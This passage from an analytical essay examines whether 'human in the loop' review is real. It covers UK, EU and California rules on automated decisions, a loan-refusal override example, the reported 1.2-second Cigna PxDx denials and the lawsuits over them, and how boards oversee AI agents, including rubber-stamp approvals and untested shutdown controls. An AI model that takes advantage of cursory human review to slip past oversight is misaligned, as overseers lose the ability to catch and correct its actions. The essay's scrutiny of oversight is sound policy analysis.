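### How Britain defines meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and has now rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. It is therefore harder to show meaningful human involvement in a loan refusal that follows directly from a score than in one that depends on an interview.

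According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Act also generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the law before 5 February 2026 prohibited them with exceptions. The company must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data.

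For ordinary data, this should weaken the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. A bank can admit that its software decides and provide the safeguards, which may cost less than paying an officer to confirm every refusal. However, more people will receive significant decisions that nobody reviewed beforehand. The incentive to claim that a person decided remains strong for decisions based on health data.

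In explaining the new test, the ICO focuses on whether a person can have real influence on a decision before it is applied. In one of its examples, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though he clicked the button to reject them. Decisions about successful candidates in the same process may have had meaningful human involvement. Employers must therefore either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate or apply the safeguards.

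The ICO also does not accept that experts who help design a scoring system count as human involvement, because their work ends long before anyone applies for the job. Its draft guidance, issued in March 2026, also says that reviewers need training in the system's logic, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in August. Courts will have to take into account the statutory code that follows it. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test.

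The same Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who has a reject button and never uses it would seem to satisfy that wording, although the ordinary test requires actual involvement.

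### California's two rules

California's privacy regulations contain the most specific definition. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) sets out the three things that involvement requires of a reviewer:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
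- She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement is stronger than a right to see other information, because the reviewer must analyse it. But the definition sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch, and a company's lawyers will see it partly as an exemption. The National Law Review calls it the "human involvement" exception and describes it as a way to avoid burdensome compliance work.

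An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the rules would still have applied to a company whose human decision-maker relied heavily on the score. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism.

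California used the idea of heavy reliance again in Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate it. The employer can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer may claim that the system was only a secondary factor, much as companies in Britain claim that theirs is only decision support.

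The weak point of human review is the information the reviewer relies on. She may check the system's result against the data it used, or against other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee for chronic absence based on timecards. The reviewer reads his file and discovers that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. If she had checked only the timecards, she would have seen that he was absent and confirmed the flag. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill that required an "independent investigation", which would have made reviewers much more likely to look beyond the system's data.

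The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025. That bill would have covered hiring and promotion as well, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom called it overly broad. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised a new version that would include "humans in the decision-making loop", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

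| Rule | What the person must do | What follows if she does it |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Consider all relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision | The prohibition does not apply |
| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
| California privacy regulations | Understand and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decision technology do not apply |
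| California Senate Bill 947 | Corroborate the output when the employer primarily relies on it | The employer may use the output, but must notify the employee |

In the first three rows, a company gains an exemption by showing that a person was involved. Under the dismissal law, a company that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so, and say whom to contact about the decision, even if a person was involved.

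### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's deadlines. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the proposal, Article 22 would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. Industry supporters welcomed the proposal as a clarification that a company may automate a decision under one of the exceptions even when a person could have made it.

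Member states' governments appear to have resisted the Commission's change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, is a revised draft for their representatives to discuss. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the article's structure seemed to have been dropped. The draft is not final law, since the European Parliament also has to agree. But there has been no report that the EU has adopted the Commission's change, so companies should still plan for the existing prohibition.

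### Four hundred refusals and two reversals

On a typical day, the officer who confirms the bank's 400 refusals overturns two of them, an override rate of 0.5%. If she reads for six hours, she has 54 seconds for each application.

If an outside agency supplies the score, the SCHUFA test applies first. A low score leads to a refusal in 99.5% of cases, which is hard to distinguish from the "almost all" in that judgment, so a court could well find that the agency makes the decisions. The agency might answer that the officer weighed other evidence and reached the same result, but it would need proof of what she read.

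If the bank calculates the score itself, the legal result depends more on her work. The bank let her two reversals stand, which is evidence of her authority but not much evidence of how she handled the other 398 applicants. If she read their payslips and bank statements, she meets the European, British and Californian tests more easily than if she saw only a score and a confirm button. Under the ICO's approach, the bank can't rely on two careful reviews if the other 398 were cursory. An average of 54 seconds makes it unlikely that she read every file carefully, though some refusals may be simple, such as when an applicant is under age.

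Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, the override rate can't settle the matter, because it combines the quality of the software with the quality of the review:

reversals = wrong refusals × catch rate + correct refusals × share overturned by mistake

The bank knows only that the total is two. Very different situations produce that number.

| Wrong refusals among the 400 | Wrong ones overturned | Correct ones overturned | Catch rate |
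|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

In the first row, both the software and the officer are excellent. In the second, she misses 38 wrong refusals a day, or about 9,500 in a year of 250 working days. In the third, she helps nobody who has a valid claim. A bank that cites the low rate as proof of accurate software assumes the first row is correct, while a critic who cites it as proof of rubber-stamping assumes one of the others is.

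A higher reversal rate would be just as ambiguous. Forty reversals a day could mean that she catches every error or that she overturns refusals at random. If regulators judged banks by the rate alone, a bank could satisfy them by telling its officer to reverse a few more refusals.

More detailed records would help. If she spends 20 minutes on each of the two reversals and five seconds on most of the others, she is probably not reviewing those. It also matters whether the cases she reverses are ones the software got wrong. The hotline staff in Allegheny County followed the risk score less often when it was faulty, which is better evidence of real review than any overall reversal rate.

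The bank would still need to know which refusals were wrong, which is difficult because it can only see whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Turan's suggestion of comparing decisions with later outcomes therefore doesn't work for refusals unless the bank lends to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

A quicker check is to take 100 of the software's proposed refusals at random each month and have a second officer decide them from the original documents, without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. If she recognises the wrong refusals, she will disagree with about ten when 10% are wrong, and most likely with none or one when 0.5% are wrong. Two careful officers can differ over the same applicant, so her disagreements don't prove error, but ten would be a reason to reopen the cases. At 15 minutes a file, the check takes 25 hours a month. Giving all 400 daily refusals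 the same attention would take 100 hours a day, or 17 officers.

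## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials

In many states, a company doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had doctors sign its refusals to pay for patients' care, but whether they reviewed the claims is disputed. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, while the bank officer who confirms 400 loan refusals a day has 54 seconds for each.

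### How PxDx worked

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, described Cigna's system in March 2023 after an investigation with The Capitol Forum, another news outlet. It relied on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". By this account, a claim went through five steps:

1. A doctor treated a patient and sent Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
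2. Software compared the two codes with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covered that procedure.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically without opening the patients' files, and each patient received a letter with the director's name on it.

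A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 denials took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Muney also explained that Cigna used PxDx because it made claims for inexpensive tests cheap to deny. The usual process, in which a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for these tests.

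In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for this test without review. Its officials estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have used up that saving, so the addition made financial sense only if each review cost much less.

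### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 104 doctors reading six hours a day for 40 working days.

The doctors could have reviewed only a small fraction of the claims carefully, even if the average hides longer reviews of difficult cases. If they had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have reviewed 1,200 of the 300,000 claims, or 0.4%, and had no time for the rest.

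Even without the 1.2-second figure, the number of denials per doctor suggests that reviews were brief. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for six hours a day, she would have had about seven seconds for each claim. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

These figures come from internal records that ProPublica did not publish in full, and no court has yet confirmed them. If they are right, two of the five conditions for a working safeguard clearly failed. The doctors lacked the capacity to review so many claims, and they lacked information because they saw the software's result but not the patient's records. They did act before the denial took effect and, as far as is known, could have refused to sign, but meeting these two conditions helped little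 because they had no grounds for refusing.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician, shows what reading the file could have revealed. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because he had persistent bone pain, and a $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered his individual case but judged it badly, upholding the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

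Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials with no further review. Appeals may be even rarer across the industry. Ali Rogin's report for PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It has since set out its position in a press release, Cigna (2023), and in a longer statement on its website. Cigna makes these points there:

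- Purpose: PxDx speeds up payment to doctors for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments.
- Scope: it covers about 50 procedures that are medically necessary only for specific diagnoses, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
- Results: Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.
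- Effect on patients: the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied claim.
- Remedies: the treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, or appeal.
- Technology: the software sorts codes and involves no algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Human review: medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and will discuss them with the treating doctor.
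- Precedent: Medicare and other insurers use similar processes.
- Money: savings go to the employers and other clients whose health plans Cigna runs, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Several of these points are compatible with ProPublica's account. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the system handled about 5 million claims in two months and promptly paid the other 94%, about 4.7 million, which benefited doctors and patients. But no doctor needed to see the paid claims, so the 94% figure isn't evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the denied ones.

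Other points are in dispute. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said the company had been paying these claims before, so a system for approving them made no sense to him. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic checks stop wrongly coded claims but do not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna maintains that Medicare does deny claims when the diagnosis code doesn't fit its coverage guidelines. The most important disagreement is over what a medical director does with a mismatch. In its statement, Cigna says directors "review" these claims but doesn't specify whether they open the patient's file or how long they take.

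Cigna could argue that doctors need little time to review a mismatch because doctors had already made the medical judgement when they wrote the coverage policy. This fairly describes many claims for chemical peels. But it also implies that the policy determined the outcome and the doctor only signed it, which is what the plaintiffs allege.

### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. It also submitted evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx.

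The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

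The judge reached the same result under a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The time spent per case was therefore enough, at this stage of the case, to support a claim that the doctors did not actually decide the requests.

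The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the plaintiffs had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to the payment they wanted, though he let them try again. The three plaintiffs whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx could not challenge its use. Some of the others could proceed with the claim that Cigna had broken its duty to follow the plans, and with the claim under California law.

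In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission matters because the California statute reserves decisions about medical necessity for health professionals.

By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) dates to November 2023. On 30 October 2026 the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).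 Cigna denies the 1.2-second allegation, and the court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### What the newer rules require

The provision of California law that the court applied in the Cigna case specified who had to make the decision but not what that person had to read. Newer rules are meant to address this. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, has a similar aim, as do federal rules that have applied since 2024 to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

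| Rule | Who must review a denial | What the reviewer must examine | Can software's recommendation be the sole basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances | No. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
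| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial individually | No list, but the director must use independent medical judgement | No. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field | The patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes | No. Software may assist, but the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances |

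These rules all apply whether or not the software is modern AI. SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna could not avoid it by showing that PxDx only matches codes. The Arizona law applies equally to a recommendation from a language model, a printed table or a nurse. This is sensible because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds gives patients little protection, whatever produced the list.

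State laws have a large gap. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to run the plan. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating those plans as insurance. Federal rules require employer plans to consult a suitable health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgement, but not for the first denial. For the many patients who never appeal, the plan's own promise that a doctor will decide may be the only protection, so the court's reading of that promise is important.

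### Telling a review from a signature

No rule in the table requires the doctor to spend a minimum time on each case or catch a minimum share of wrong denials. SB 1120 lets state regulators inspect the software, but they would need the insurer's records of the doctor's work to see what the doctor did with the software's output.

Under the Arizona law, the simplest evidence is how the doctor signed. If she approved 50 denials with one click, she did not review them individually. In California and for Medicare Advantage, the rules require the doctor to consider what is in the patient's records, so the regulator can check whether she opened them before signing. An insurer that never requested the records can't show that she considered them.

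A very short time per case can prove that no review took place, since nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did take place, because a doctor can leave a file open while she answers e-mail. If regulators set a minimum of two minutes, insurers could comply by adding a timer to the signature page. Variation in review times is harder to fake. Simple cases should take less time than complicated ones, so a doctor who spends exactly the minimum on both is probably waiting for the timer.

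To judge the quality of reviews, a regulator has to check the decisions themselves. Appeals are a poor sample because patients who appeal differ from those who give up. Independent doctors could instead re-examine 200 random denials in a blind check like the one for the bank's loan refusals. At 15 minutes each, this would take 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials. If the independent doctors would have approved 20 of the 200 claims, an insurer with 300,000 denials may have wrongly refused about 30,000.

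### The doctor who examines the patient

In June 2026 a piece in *The Lancet* discussed the use of "human in the loop" as symbolic reassurance. A PxDx denial letter fits that description. Van Terheyden's letter had a medical director's signature, which would lead most patients to believe a doctor had considered their case.

His own doctor had one patient in the room, could ask where the pain was, and ordered a test that could prove the suspicion wrong. If software had advised against the test, the doctor could have judged that advice using evidence from outside the software. A doctor in that position can still be misled, as the radiologists reading mammograms were. The remedy there is to improve the doctor's judgement, but Cigna's medical directors would first have needed the patients' files and about 250 times as long to read them.

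An insurer that has to provide both will probably find some denials no longer worth making. Before PxDx, Cigna paid for the nerve test every time because checking each claim cost too much. Insurers may respond to the new laws by paying for other cheap tests without checking each claim.

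## What boards are told

Directors who ask how their company controls its AI agents may read in a report that there is a human in the loop. An executive can use that phrase to answer both who is responsible and what stops a harmful action. But the board still doesn't know which actions people review, who reviews them or how many errors they catch.

### What executives mean by it

Some executives give "human in the loop" a definite meaning. At the IT services company Cognizant, it means that people must sign off on transactions an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Cognizant designs its agents to require this sign-off. Babak Hodjat, its chief AI officer, says the company is moving more work to human-on-the-loop supervision as its trust in the agents grows. A director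 who heard this could ask which transactions still need sign-off and who decides when to drop the requirement.

Directors also use the phrase. Manjula Talreja, who sits on a technology company's board, says in McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* that "we always ask about keeping humans in the loop". Her reason is that AI systems invent facts and guardrails fail even when a company thinks it is ready for full autonomy. The question is reasonable, but management can truthfully answer yes even if one employee clicks "approve" on 400 requests a day.

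Other executives think the phrase offers false comfort. "Human-in-the-loop is the French fries of AI governance -- the comfort food," the investment executive Shadman Zafar told a conference, according to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* He thinks companies use it to avoid the hard work of designing proper controls. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, compares it to asking someone to sign a form that nobody reads. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, calls the idea "a dangerous fallacy" for agents that work at high speed.

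These critics disagree about the remedy. Zafar would have people set the limits within which agents work and check that those limits hold. Tidwell would move people to auditing the rules and the agents' recorded reasoning. Leiva would keep the reviewer but give her real authority, including the right to stop an agent without penalty. All three offer opinions, and none measured how well reviewers perform, though Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers supports their suspicion that people can approve out of habit.

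Akira Bell, who heads both IT and information security at the research company Mathematica, described the pressure behind the phrase at the same conference as Zafar. She said non-technical colleagues sometimes want her to have "a magic wand", so that she makes AI easy to use and also takes responsibility for the risk. A report that mentions a human in the loop lets everyone in the room believe that somebody has agreed to do both.

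### What advisers tell directors to ask

The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), a British checklist, suggests that directors ask whether there is "a human-in-the-loop process" for high-stakes or automated decisions. Its glossary defines the term as a person being "still part of the decision-making", which would cover the Cigna doctors as ProPublica described them. A director would learn more from any one of the checklist's questions about whether frontline staff have the tools and time to challenge AI outputs, whether the board has named a director or committee to be accountable, or whether the company has a clear process for pausing a harmful system.

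*Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow* (Magee, 2026), published by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States, starts with a transaction that an agent has already posted to the accounts. The audit committee wants to know what happened, who authorised the agent's scope and whether any human reviewed the output. Magee, a serving director, writes that most management teams can't reconstruct the trail. That is his judgement, not a survey result, but a board can easily check its own management team by picking one transaction and asking to see the record.

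The NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) includes a discussion guide for board decisions on AI, a set of cybersecurity metrics and a sample cybersecurity report to the board. Directors who already receive such a report could ask management to add figures on human review.

*Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, tells directors more frankly than most that companies are moving from approving each decision beforehand to supervising agents as they work. It says this should be a deliberate choice based on risk. It suggests asking whether the company has tested its override and shutdown mechanisms, and adds that "it is not enough for this to work in policy". KPMG sells AI assurance, so it gains when boards demand evidence, but the demand is still sound. AB Magazine, published by the accountants' body ACCA, likewise warns of documented oversight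 that "looks credible on paper but fails completely in operation".

Boards may also hear that keeping a human in the loop is out of date. An article for boards by ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes agentic AI as a technology "where the idea is not to have a human in the loop". A director who has also read the Institute of Directors' checklist could fairly wonder which advice to follow, but both can be right about different actions. A company might let an agent sort invoices alone and still require a person to approve a payment to a new bank account. The report to the board should list which actions the agent can take alone and which need a person's approval.

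Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, look mainly at the board itself. Glass Lewis and ISS are the two largest. According to a speaker in Corporate Board Member's *The Board’s New AI Mandate*, Glass Lewis and some large investors have updated their guidelines on AI, and ISS is close to doing the same. She said they expect companies to show that directors understand AI, and to document training and oversight frameworks in the papers sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. Directors who fall short could lose votes. This is one speaker's summary of the policies. If it is accurate, a company can meet the expectation with a training record and a committee charter, but an investor can't learn from either whether anyone catches an agent's mistakes.

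### What the surveys measure

Many board presentations cite the finding that only 21% of companies have "a mature model" for governing autonomous agents. The figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior managers and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All worked for organisations that already used AI daily, so the figure doesn't describe companies in general.

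With a random sample of that size, chance would move the result by only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The definition is a much larger source of doubt. Deloitte prints the survey question beneath most of its charts but not beside the 21%, and it doesn't define "mature". One respondent may have meant a written policy and another a tested shutdown procedure. The respondents were also describing their own employers.

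Deloitte's other figures make the gap look less alarming today but more alarming in the near future. Only 23% of the companies were using agents to at least a moderate extent, so many of those without a mature governance model had few agents to govern. Deloitte doesn't report whether the 21% with a mature model and the 23% are largely the same companies. But 74% expected at least moderate use within two years. If the share with a mature model stayed at 21%, more than half of the companies surveyed would then be using agents at least moderately without what they consider a mature model.

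UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)* cites McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which about 30% of organisations had reached "meaningful maturity" in governing agents. That is nine points higher than Deloitte's figure, but the difference could reflect progress, a different sample or a looser standard, so a board shouldn't read it as a trend. Both firms also have a commercial interest in low scores, because they sell advice on AI.

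Surveys by directors' own bodies have less of a commercial motive, but they ask different questions. In the Institute of Directors' March 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, half said their organisation used AI, and a quarter were concerned that it had no internal AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. *Director Essentials* describes an NACD survey that asked 211 respondents from public companies which AI oversight activities their boards had performed. The answers record activities such as meetings and briefings, but a board could perform every activity listed without learning its reviewers' catch rate.

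An executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks writes in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that 57% of IT leaders think their organisations will have stopped using human approval for agents within twelve months. The figure deserves no weight, because he attributes it to "recent research" without naming the researcher, the sample or the question. His company also makes networking products with AI features, and the article recommends the kind of controls that customers for those products would need to buy.

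### Which duties bind directors

A board that ignores that guidance breaks no law or other rule. But directors also have binding duties that a careless claim about human review could breach, alongside commitments that nobody can enforce.

| Source | What it asks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | A good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and act on its warnings | Binding, through shareholder lawsuits |
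| American securities law | No misleading statements to investors on important matters | Binding, through regulators and lawsuits |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | A yearly declaration on whether material controls worked | Companies must comply or explain why not |
| White House accord | A board committee and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| Directors' institutes and advisory firms | Questions to ask management | Advice only |

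More than half of America's large listed companies are registered in Delaware. Its courts established in the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors have a duty to monitor the company. They breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it shows. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the one risk that could destroy the business.

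In *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), the law firm Fenwick applies this reasoning to AI and advises that directors have a duty to implement and monitor AI governance, particularly where AI is "a mission-critical risk to the business". That duty plausibly applies to the directors of a bank whose AI agents approve loans. But plaintiffs have to prove bad faith, and they rarely succeed. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers compromised its software, and lost in 2022 because they had shown, at most, that the directors' oversight was poor. A board that accepts "human in the loop" without asking more has probably not broken Delaware law. Its position would be weaker if it had read and ignored an incident report showing that the reviewers approved everything.

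The duty not to mislead investors is stricter because it applies to individual statements. American listed companies describe their main risks in an annual filing called Form 10-K. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* cites a count by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, in which 380 of the S&P 500 companies added or expanded descriptions of AI as a material risk. The number of these companies that mentioned AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*.

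Companies have a legal reason to write these passages. Well-drafted risk factors help defend a company against fraud claims, as the law firm White & Case explains in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*. But the defence can fail if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court held this in 2021 in a case against Google's parent, Alphabet, over a privacy flaw. By the same logic, a company shouldn't warn that its reviewers "may" miss errors if its tests show that they regularly do.

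The SEC also pursues "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, which *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings* (Morrison, 2026) lists among current disclosure concerns. In one case, Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that it eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that the great majority of orders had needed human help. The same law would apply to the opposite misstatement, a claim of careful human review where there is almost none, if the claim mattered to investors.

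Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code asks the boards of British listed companies to declare in the annual report whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and to describe any that were not. The listing rules require a company to either make the declaration or explain why it hasn't. The provision applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will publish their first declarations in early 2027. Each board decides which controls are material. If a board counts human approval of an AI agent's payments as one of them, the directors need some evidence that the approval worked before they declare it effective.

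The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 adds no legal duty. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls over what their models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems;
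- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints much of the accord's text. The accord usefully gives directors a second source of information, because the committee hears from the outside auditor as well as from management, but each company can choose its own auditor and standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company's auditor could plant errors and run shutdown drills while another's only reads the policy documents, and both boards would receive a clean report.

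A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded. If one of them falsely told investors that it had carried out the accord's controls, the investors could sue over that statement, even though nobody could sue over the missing controls.

### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a further use for a human in the loop, which she called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and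 much of the blame fell on them.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that blame can be shared even when the operator was clearly at fault. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

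A reviewer of agent requests could end up in Vasquez's position with less control than Vasquez had. Suppose the reviewer approves a fraudulent transfer after the company has given her 15 seconds per request and only the agent's summary to read. The log would show her name and the time of her click, but not the manager's decision to triple the number of agents without hiring anyone.

The usual reply is that a company still needs a named approver, because nobody answers for a decision that everybody is responsible for. Lena Smart, who represents a standard for governing AI agents, said at the conference where Zafar spoke that her first question is who owns the decision when something goes wrong. A named approver who knows she will have to explain her decision also has a reason to read the request, and anyone the agent harms has somebody to complain to.

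Both arguments are right, and a company can satisfy both by making two people accountable. The approver answers for reading each request with ordinary care. An executive answers for the conditions the approver works under: how many requests arrive, what evidence she sees and whether her refusals stand. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, already applies a version of this in financial regulation. Each senior manager has defined responsibilities, and the regulator can act against her personally if her area breaks the rules and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if a junior employee took the action that broke them.

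A partner at KPMG in India suggests in Business Today that leaders ask three questions about every AI system: who the human in the loop is, how that person was prepared for the role, and who will replace them. The executive is responsible for the second and third, because reviewers cannot train themselves or appoint their own successors.

### A report with numbers

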